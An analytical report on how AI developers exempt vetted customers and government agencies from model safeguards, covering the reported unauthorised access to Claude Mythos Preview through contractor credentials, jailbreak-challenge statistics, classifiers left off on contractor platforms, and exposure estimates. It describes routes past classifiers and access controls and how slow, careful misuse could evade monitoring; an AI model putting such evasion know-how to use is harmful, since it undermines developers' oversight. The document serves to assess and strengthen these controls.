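The main documented case of outsiders reaching a restricted model is from April 2026. On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord group gained access to it. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members reportedly entered with the contractor's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

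Mythos Preview was a restricted release, and the group got in through a supplier, so this was not strictly an abuse of a customer's exemption. But the same thing could happen with an exempt customer's account, because one person with legitimate access can let in unvetted people.

The group had used the model regularly since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic then said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had detected the group first, though the company may have known more than it disclosed. The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, so monitoring designed to detect attacks might not have flagged its activity.

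Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* also reported a spokesperson's statement that the breach had not affected Anthropic's systems. The reports mention an investigation but no specific change to Anthropic's controls. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blamed the practice of relying on suppliers' environments instead of technical controls to restrict a model.

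David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because about 40 companies had access to Mythos Preview, so thousands of people could probably use it. Anthropic now limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation, which reduces that kind of exposure but would not stop one of those users from sharing an account.

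Few other cases are public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described an incident in which an approved customer abused an exemption or a thief used one. The programmes are young, and the controls may be working, but the developers may also have missed some misuse or dealt with it privately to protect a customer or an investigation.

The Mythos case became public because someone who knew about the group spoke to a journalist. A criminal using a stolen account to break into companies would have good reason to stay silent, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that serious abuse is rare. Developers could provide better evidence, without naming any customer, by publishing how many exemptions they had suspended, what kind of failure led to each suspension, and how long the misuse had lasted before they noticed.

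## Judging whether the substitute controls protect as well

A lack of reported abuse can't show that vetting and monitoring protect as well as the safeguard they replaced. In 2025, Anthropic's criterion 6 set the harder test of equivalent assurance. Applying it requires estimating how much protection a classifier guard and its substitute each give, then comparing the two. In May 2025 Anthropic published a lot of evidence about its classifiers but very little about the substitute. It has changed the classifiers since, so the figures are out of date, but they still show what a proper comparison would need.

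### What the classifier guard was worth

In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the first question, and four of them (just over 1%) got past all eight. Anthropic estimated that the fastest of the four needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50 hours.

Contestants who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the last, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader that scored their attempts. A real weapon-maker would have no grader and might not know whether an answer was right, so in that respect the challenge probably made the attacker's job look easier than it is.

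Anthropic also ran attacks saved from its bug bounty against the smaller classifiers it was about to deploy, which blocked 98.3% of them. An earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1%. This is good evidence about known attacks, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

To measure how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, Anthropic scored the answers by how many useful details they contained. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points, and answers from a model with no safeguards averaged 7.0. Part of the gap may be because contestants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

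Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether this loss of quality matters in practice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus, and split them into three groups of eight. One had only internet search, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a guarded model plus a jailbreak that an expert had built. The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. With groups this small, the evidence is weak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

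Anthropic also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its safeguard would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The substitute controls therefore only have to protect as well as a safeguard that Anthropic expected to be regularly vulnerable.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated red-teaming system and met its goal of matching or beating its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It compared the system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

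### What Anthropic published about the substitute

In an appendix to its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic matches each ASL-3 criterion to the evidence for it. For trusted users, it cites a two-sentence section on access controls. That section states that some users with a legitimate business need can use models without the real-time classifiers, and that Anthropic vets these users manually.

In the rest of the case, Anthropic only listed its controls and judged abuse of an exemption unlikely. The published version doesn't give the number of exempt customers, the results of any tests of the vetting, or how long Anthropic would take to notice a stolen account. The internal version contains more detail and may cover some of this.

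Calling abuse "unlikely" is also different from calling the protection "equivalent". Suppose an outsider needs 50 hours to get past the classifiers, while an employee of an exempt laboratory needs no time. Abuse by such employees may still be unlikely because there are few of them, but the protection against each one is weaker than it was before the exemption. Anthropic could defend its reasoning by citing its reading of the standard as a whole, which was that it had to place significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm because nobody could yet quantify the risk reliably. That is a sensible way to decide where to focus effort, but it leaves out the comparison that criterion 6 called for.

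Confidence in a safeguard depends on how well it has been tested as well as on the underlying risk. Hundreds of people had tried to defeat the classifiers, but Anthropic published no evidence that anyone had tried to talk their way through the vetting. The vetting may have been just as safe, particularly while Anthropic was admitting only organisations it already knew, but the published evidence does not show that it was.

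Anthropic's plan for checking the exemptions later was narrow too. It said it would judge whether its access controls were still sufficient by watching for reports of leaked credentials, especially from exempt organisations. This could reveal someone selling a key, but it would miss an impostor the company had approved or an employee misusing her own account.

### Evidence that would fill the gap

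A developer testing its vetting with fake applications would need to reject about 300 of them, without a single approval, to show that fewer than 1% get through. If staff rejected all of only 30, the true share that get through could still be as high as 10%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of tries.

Monitoring needs a different test. With a customer's consent, a red team could take over one of its exempt accounts and request things outside the approved project, without warning the people who review alerts. The developer would record how many of these intrusions it caught and how many days it took to catch each one. Some of the testers should work slowly and imitate the customer's normal requests, as a careful thief would.

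Anthropic's virus trial could also have included a fourth group with the access an exempt customer gets, where the classifiers are off but the model's trained refusals remain. If this group's plans were as good as those of the group with the unguarded model, a stolen exemption would be much more useful to an attacker than the jailbreak Anthropic tested.

The developer would also have to say how many organisations and people hold exemptions. It could publish all of this without naming any customers. Outsiders could then replace the invented numbers in the next example with real ones.

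### An illustrative calculation

Suppose 200 organisations have exemptions. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of a compromise that lets an attacker use its access, and the developer takes 14 days to notice each one. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). On average there would be 0.2 compromises a year, which at 14 days each makes 2.8 days of exposure a year.

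With 10,000 exempt users and the same rates, the developer should expect ten compromises and 140 days of exposure. The table shows how the result depends on each assumption.

| Exempt customers | Yearly chance of compromise, each | Days to detection | Chance of at least one | Expected exposure per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 14 | 18% | 2.8 days |
| 200 | 0.1% | 90 | 18% | 18 days |
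| 200 | 1% | 14 | 87% | 28 days |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 14 | 63% | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 14 | Almost certain | 140 days |

Anthropic forecast at most 36 to 73 days of exposure a year from public jailbreaks. On the original assumptions, exempting 200 organisations adds far less than that, while exempting 10,000 users adds about 140 days, roughly two to four times as much. Exempt users would add as much exposure as public jailbreaks once there were between 2,600 and 5,200 of them. Some of the 140 days would overlap, because two attackers could have access at the same time, so the number of calendar days affected would be nearer 116.

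The expected exposure also depends on whether a customer is an organisation or a person. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, so 200 organisations at that limit would have 15,000 users. If the 0.1% applied to each user, the expected exposure would rise from 2.8 days to 210.

A day with a public universal jailbreak is worse than a day with a compromised exemption, because anyone who finds the jailbreak can use it, while a compromised exemption usually gives access to only one person or group.

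On the other hand, exempt users get the model's full help except where the model itself refuses. In Anthropic's trial, the jailbreak gave novices no measurable advantage over internet search, while the unguarded model clearly helped. If other jailbreaks help as little as that one did, 14 days of exempt access could be more dangerous than 73 days of jailbreaks.

Consecutive days of access are also more useful than scattered ones to a novice who needs weeks or months of guidance, because someone relying on public jailbreaks would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed them. But Anthropic admitted that a novice might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. In that case, even detection within 14 days could come too late.

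The calculation also treats each compromise as independent. If many customers used the same login software, one flaw could expose dozens of them in the same week. The yearly average might not change much, but the worst year would be far worse. The calculation doesn't fit a state either, because a state might itself decide to misuse the model.

For a few hundred well-supervised customers, vetting and monitoring plausibly protect about as well as the 2025 classifiers did. This becomes less plausible with each customer the developer adds, unless the developer also gets better at preventing or noticing compromises.

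### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the company's new policy, still listed manual vetting among the protections and named the "evolution of access controls for exemptions" as future work. It rated the risk of Anthropic's models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible.

Six months later the company had to correct that rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its biology classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic said many of the vendors could not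 have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Anthropic had not considered the platforms in its February report. It now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low.

The episode shows what happened when a large group had no classifier and only light vetting, although these contractors were not trusted users and nobody had decided to exempt them. Anthropic searched every message they had sent using a model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use.

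If all 50,000 people had access for the full eleven months, a 0.1% yearly chance of misuse would have produced about 46 cases. Finding none suggests that the real rate in this group was much lower, perhaps below one in 15,000 a year. This is encouraging for vetting, but the estimate assumes that the search caught every case and that all the contractors had access throughout. The contractors also may not have known that the classifiers were off, whereas someone who steals an exempt account probably chooses it because they are off.

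The evidence on detection is worse. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so the problem lasted eleven months, compared with the 14 days in the example. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts, which it would not have for a customer with zero data retention.

The August report also describes a few contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes. Nearly all the exposure happened before Anthropic found out, so a developer that wants to show equivalence should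 measure its detection time first.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's vetting files, so they depend on what it publishes and on the few people it gives access. Anthropic's August disclosures suggest that its Risk Reports can be frank. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily revealed, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

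The rules on redaction limit that danger somewhat, because Anthropic must disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason. The reasons can include legal and contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. For a reader interested in exemptions, the kind of fact that is missing matters. A developer has good reasons to hide a customer's name or the details of a monitoring system, but it is harder to see why it would need to hide how many exemptions it has granted or how long it takes to detect a stolen account.

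For models past the automated-research threshold, outside review is required if a report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so some of them could object if the public version hid too much. The Next Web noted that by August the Trust had not used its own power to request a review.

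A full review has fairly strong terms. The Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. They may publish anything except confidential information.

Reviews of the August report were done on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used only the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR had better terms by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended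 on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Neither review covers chemical and biological weapons, the part of a Risk Report that should describe the controls on exempt users, but future reviews could. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR's team has begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator with that much access could read a sample of applications, see which alerts staff investigated, and run the tests of vetting and monitoring described above.

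Anthropic does not promise to publish the Responsible Scaling Officer's reviews of major contracts. About once a year, a third party checks only whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, so it could confirm that the officer had reviewed a contract but not that the decision was wise.

OpenAI gives outsiders less evidence to judge by. Its Safeguards Reports are internal, and its framework doesn't require it to mark where it has redacted or summarised what it publishes about safeguards, so a reader may not know that anything is missing. Outside experts test the safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. When OpenAI publishes details of a permissive model, it is most useful to check which risks the company addresses by trusting users, and whether it gives any evidence for that trust beyond the lack of detected abuse.

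Independent scoring can show how much a framework commits a developer to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

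Every company scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated level, outsiders can't tell how safe the original safeguard was supposed to be, or whether the substitute falls short of it. This also affects enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily prove that a developer had skipped a required test of its vetting than that its protections had become less robust overall.

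## Whether government agencies are admitted by default

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule that automatically exempts government agencies. xAI, which develops Grok, comes closest, because it names government agencies among those that may get its models' full functionality. In practice, some US agencies got access much sooner than others in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was using Claude Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, waited about two months for access.

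### Governments in the written policies

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists steps the company may take to keep a model's risks acceptable. One is to offer the model's full functionality only to "a limited set of trusted parties, partners, and government agencies". xAI's earlier *Risk Management Framework* (2025) used the same phrase.

xAI does not promise access to any agency. It says only that it "may" grant it, and a limited set implies that it would choose some agencies and not others. The word "trusted" is also ambiguous. If it describes everyone on the list, an agency has to earn xAI's trust as a company would. If it describes only the "parties", being a government agency is enough. xAI doesn't explain how it would choose, or which countries' agencies it has in mind.

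"Full functionality" is vague too. It could include answers that the safeguards normally block, or only features that ordinary customers don't get. xAI's 2025 rule on blocked answers was clearer. xAI could let its models respond to dangerous requests from "vetted, highly trusted users" whom it knew to have good purposes, such as safety auditors and large business customers. xAI removed this rule from the weapons section of its 2026 framework but kept the phrase about government agencies.

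Criterion 6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause on trusted users, does not mention governments. The rest of the policy mostly presents states as a danger. Anthropic set a higher capability threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and it listed some state-sponsored hackers among the attackers its security had to stop.

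Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions government settings once, in the row on misaligned AI. Anthropic warns there that AI systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings" might one day be able to commit serious sabotage. This warning concerns harm an AI might do to an agency, not misuse of the AI by the agency.

Another passage in version 3.4 is more relevant to government customers. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states". The recommendation makes no exception for a developer's own government. However, it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. It also applies only above a very high capability threshold.

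In its April 2026 plan for cyber defence, which is not a safety framework, OpenAI said it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to federal, state and local government users and give them technical support suited to their work. It also said that, for all users, more powerful or permissive models call for stronger vetting, security commitments and monitoring, and it did not exempt governments. However, it promised to create "pathways" for them, which could mean anything from the usual application with extra help to a much lighter check.

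OpenAI's terms for organisations suggest that government agencies have to apply. The terms include a liability exception for government entities, which the company would hardly need if agencies never filled in the form.

### Three ways to read the silence

In 2025, Criterion 6 applied to "trusted users" but did not specify whether they could include, for example, an army laboratory that wanted Anthropic's biology classifiers switched off for vaccine work.

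On one reading, the rule covers governments like any other user, so Anthropic would have had to show that its controls on the laboratory gave as much assurance as the classifiers. This is the most natural reading, because a rule about users normally applies to all of them unless it makes an exception. It also fits the access system Anthropic described in 2024, which made no exception for public bodies.

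Another reading is that Anthropic assumes governments are trustworthy. A company might assume this because an army laboratory has its own security staff, a legal mandate and employees who have passed background checks. But if Anthropic relied on those reasons, it did not write them into the policy, and nobody outside the company could check whether they held for a particular laboratory.

The policy may also have been written without governments in mind. The example controls in criterion 6 include monitoring and log retention, which are much easier to arrange with a drug company than with a laboratory whose work is secret. The standard also applied in a partner's environment, presumably including a government network, but the policy does not explain what to do if the partner cannot legally show Anthropic its logs.

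The wording favours the reading that governments are treated like anyone else, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does in practice. If the ordinary rule applies, critics can reasonably ask for the comparison of old and new controls that Anthropic should have for each exempt agency. If Anthropic assumes that governments are trustworthy, critics can ask it to explain why. If nobody considered the case, the policy needs a new clause.

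The clause on trusted users never covered cybersecurity, so the choice among the three readings makes little difference there. Most of the known government use of restricted models in 2026 was in cybersecurity.

### Testing a model and putting it to work

A government agency may want a model for testing, to find out what it can do, or for operational use, to do the agency's own job. News reports often call both "access".

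The clearest example of testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* that developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

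Testers need those versions because a model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could write one if someone bypassed its safeguards.

CAISI is therefore a documented case of an agency receiving models with safeguards removed. But each developer first signed an agreement with it, and the purpose was to measure risk. The testing also did not give the government a veto over releases. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking them.

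Operational use carries different risks from testing. A test normally produces a report about the model, and the developer can withdraw the unguarded version when the test ends. An agency that uses a model for its work may keep it for years, give it to many more staff and use it on real networks. The agency also keeps whatever the model finds, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software.

Testing a model's capabilities can overlap with using them. If an agency tests whether a model can find weaknesses in a real foreign network and the model succeeds, the agency learns of weaknesses it could exploit later, even if everyone involved regarded the exercise as a test.

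### The NSA gets Mythos and CISA waits

Agencies were using these companies' models well before Mythos. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. The next month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon then broke down. The company had restricted certain military uses of its models and declined to relax some of those restrictions. The Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" and moved in February 2026 to stop doing business with it and to make Pentagon vendors do the same. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

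Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, during this dispute. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits. An Anthropic official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

Twelve days later, the NSA was using the model, Anthropic's most powerful, according to two sources quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose leaders were arguing in court at the time that the company's tools were a threat.

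CISA had been briefed, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that it was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and that some other agencies were using the model. Giving those agencies access but not CISA seems a mistake if the aim was to help defenders first. CISA helps protect banks, power plants and other civilian systems, whereas the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

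Nobody has publicly explained the order. CISA may not have asked for the model, or Anthropic may have preferred an agency with more technical staff. CISA was also in a weak position. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that President Trump still associated it with a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

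*US to evaluate upcoming models* recounts that the White House objected when Anthropic planned to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. Officials were concerned about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and its existing users. The second concern makes sense only if they expected the government to have a claim on the model.

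However, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to access Mythos or use it on their networks. The next day, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were considering having CISA use the model to scan other federal agencies' networks.

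*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had received the model about a week earlier. CISA therefore got access around the time the White House was reportedly still discussing it. The White House may have approved the access, or Anthropic and CISA may have gone ahead during those discussions. CISA still lacked clear White House guidance on using the model after receiving it.

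"Full" access does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had removed any safeguards, because an agency could have complete use of the standard version and still have some requests refused.

CISA seems to have used Mythos. CPO Magazine cited an anonymous inside source who said that the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team was scanning government software with the model and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. The team tests other federal agencies' security, so this would be operational use for defence. The account is unconfirmed.

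### An agency can lose access too

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) attributed it to an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

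The later explanation fits better with Anthropic's decision to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone after the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals. If it is correct, the NSA lost access because of that order, not because anyone had reassessed the agency. Only parts of the NSA lost access, so others may have reached Mythos by another route or may never have had Mythos 5.

Anthropic needed the US government's permission to restore access to its Mythos model. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported on 27 June that selected organisations were getting the model back. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) attributed the original block to national security concerns. Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, drawing on other outlets,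 reported that the permission covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their non-American staff.

The government was deciding which customers Anthropic could serve, and some of those customers were government agencies. Their place on the list shows that the administration approved of them, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic or anyone else outside the government had vetted them.

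Mythos 5 comes with some safeguards lifted, so the parts of the NSA that used it probably had an exemption as well as access to a restricted model. Anthropic has not said publicly which safeguards the agency's version lacked.

### What the NSA was doing with Mythos by August

In August, Defense One cited *New York Times* reporting that the NSA was using versions of Mythos "on an experimental basis". Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

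Finding vulnerabilities in military networks so they can be fixed is ordinary defensive work, whatever the agency calls it. The work on foreign networks is harder to classify. The NSA may have tested the model on copies or old data, or it may have examined live systems. The public description fits either possibility. If the systems were live, the NSA could have obtained a list of ways into an adversary's computers.

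Defense One also reported that the NSA had obtained "carveouts" with Anthropic. These could be exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy, exemptions from safeguards, or arrangements that let the NSA keep working with Anthropic even though the agency's parent department had blacklisted the company.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the models the NSA was using or the companies it was talking to, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased system. He said that people at the agency would always check that its use of AI complied with the law.

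As Defense One pointed out, the NSA could use a model through a company's own service, run a copy inside a government environment, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. A developer has much more control when the agency uses its service, because it can watch for misuse and cut off access. If the NSA runs its own copy, the developer may not see any of how it is used.

Kosiba's statement was a request and gave no right of access. A national security directive from June requires defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", but as described it applies only to the agencies, so a developer can still refuse to sell to them.

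### The voluntary testing programme

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route to new models. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other offices, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

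The order bans mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so the handover is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA makes the decision through "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest".

A participating developer gives the government access before its other trusted partners. This is the closest US policy comes to admitting agencies by default, but the access is only for testing and only covers models above the threshold from developers that agree to take part. It is unclear from public descriptions of the order whether developers would supply the models with safeguards on or off. The government would probably want them off, as CAISI does, because the aim is to measure hacking ability.

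It is also unclear whether the NSA can keep a model, or what it learned from one, after the test. The NSA both sets the programme's threshold and is a keen customer. A developer that gave the agency a model without safeguards for 30 days might reasonably want a written promise that the agency would use it only for measurement.

Such promises may exist, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. In June, soon after the executive order, a US senator wrote to the government about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

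The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can download those models without anyone's permission, so its wish for access to "all" models concerns the closed ones, where a company decides who can use them.

Kosiba's August remarks did not show that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it. In September, Defense One (2026) still described the NSA as helping to implement the order.

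### OpenAI's models in government offices

Most agencies will get access to advanced AI in a much more ordinary way. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that OpenAI had made its GPT‑5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise. The public had been able to use them since July.

The service has an authorisation from FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. Through FedRAMP, the government checks whether the supplier is secure enough to handle its data, not whether an agency can be trusted with a less guarded model.

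Nothing suggests that federal users get fewer refusals by default. An agency's security team that wanted GPT‑5.6 Sol to refuse less would need either approval for Daybreak or a separate agreement.

OpenAI's April plan also counted CISA-supported programmes among the intermediaries that would reach small organisations. In that role, the agency would help bring in other users and might never use the model itself.

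OpenAI does not appear to have published which agencies are in Daybreak, which tiers they hold or how it checked them. Anthropic does not appear to have published this information for its current model, Mythos 5.2, either. Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber both came out in November, and as of early December it is not publicly known which agencies have obtained access to either model.

### Default admission against the record

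The table brings the cases together.

| Who had access, and when | Version | Use | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, since 2024 | Public and unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | Testing | Which safeguards developers removed |
| NSA, April 2026 | Mythos Preview, restricted | Not disclosed at the time | Whether Anthropic lifted any safeguards |
| CISA, June 2026 | Mythos Preview, restricted | Reportedly operational, for defence | Who approved it, and what "full" access included |
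| Parts of the NSA, June 2026 | Mythos 5, restricted, with some safeguards lifted | Not disclosed | Which safeguards, and for which staff |
| NSA, August 2026 | "Versions" of Mythos, restricted | Called experimental, but partly on real networks | The terms of the "carveouts" |
| Federal agencies, August 2026 | GPT‑5.6, the ordinary model | Operational | How many agencies use it |
| Government users of OpenAI's cyber programme, planned from April 2026 | Depends on the tier | Operational, for defence | Which agencies OpenAI has approved |
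| The voluntary testing programme, from June 2026 | Unreleased models above a secret threshold | Testing | Whether it has begun, and with what safeguards |

"Default admission" could mean several things, and the record bears on each differently.

The broadest claim of default admission is that any agency can get a restricted model as soon as it wants one. CISA's two-month wait is evidence against this, as is the fact that some agency leaders did not know how to get Mythos. The evidence would be stronger if it were known that CISA asked for the model in April and Anthropic refused.

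A narrower claim, that developers admit national security agencies without vetting them, has some support but is unproven. The NSA started using Mythos Preview quickly, even though Anthropic and the NSA's parent department were in a lawsuit at the time. But Anthropic already had national security customers and may have judged the NSA on that experience. It has not published the basis for its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it assessed the NSA quickly or not at all.

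Admission by default could also mean that governments routinely get models with fewer safeguards. This reading has the least support in the record. Federal offices that use GPT‑5.6 have the ordinary model. CAISI gets versions with fewer safeguards, but under agreements and for testing. The best candidate for an example is the parts of the NSA that used Mythos 5, but the companies in Project Glasswing also got a model with safeguards lifted.

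The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a developer can refuse to relax its rules for a very powerful customer. But the dispute was about what the military could do with the models, so it is not proof that developers refuse to defer to governments on vetting. A company can enforce limits on use while doing little to check which people at an agency have access or how they use it.

Some government agencies went without restricted models in 2026, for reasons that included missing guidance, an export control order and possibly weak standing with the White House. In the public cases, no developer examined an agency and turned it down as a misuse risk. A company that has never refused an agency might have had good reasons to admit each one, or it might not be checking them.

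The US government now helps vet other customers through joint reviews with Anthropic for Specialized Access. This gives Anthropic a second opinion on applicants such as a power company or a private testing firm. If the NSA applied, the second opinion would come from its own government, and Anthropic has not said who would provide an independent one.

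## What vetting a state would involve

Knowing that the NSA had passed the checks Anthropic uses on a small testing firm would not help predict what the agency would do with the model. The NSA would pass nearly all of them, because it has existed since 1952, its headquarters' location is publicly known, and it employs some of the world's most skilled hackers.

Those checks mostly catch impostors and amateurs, but hardly anyone could pose as a national intelligence agency for long. Vetting a state is difficult because it requires predicting what its leaders will order.

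Misuse at a private firm usually means that someone has broken the rules, but at a government agency the worst uses could be official policy. If a minister ordered staff to track journalists with a model, they would do it from valid accounts, during office hours, and with their manager's approval. A developer would not detect this by checking for unfamiliar devices or for an employee whose requests fit no current project.

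The exposure estimate for stolen access therefore doesn't measure this danger. A government that decided to misuse a model could do so through all its accounts at once and continue until somebody stopped it. There is also no sensible yearly rate to put in the formula, because the chance of misuse may change with the next election.

A developer also has fewer remedies against a government customer than against a firm. It can sue a firm or report it to the police, but the government customer may be the police, and secrecy laws may stop the developer's staff from describing what they saw. The developer cannot cut off a copy of its model that runs inside the agency's own network.

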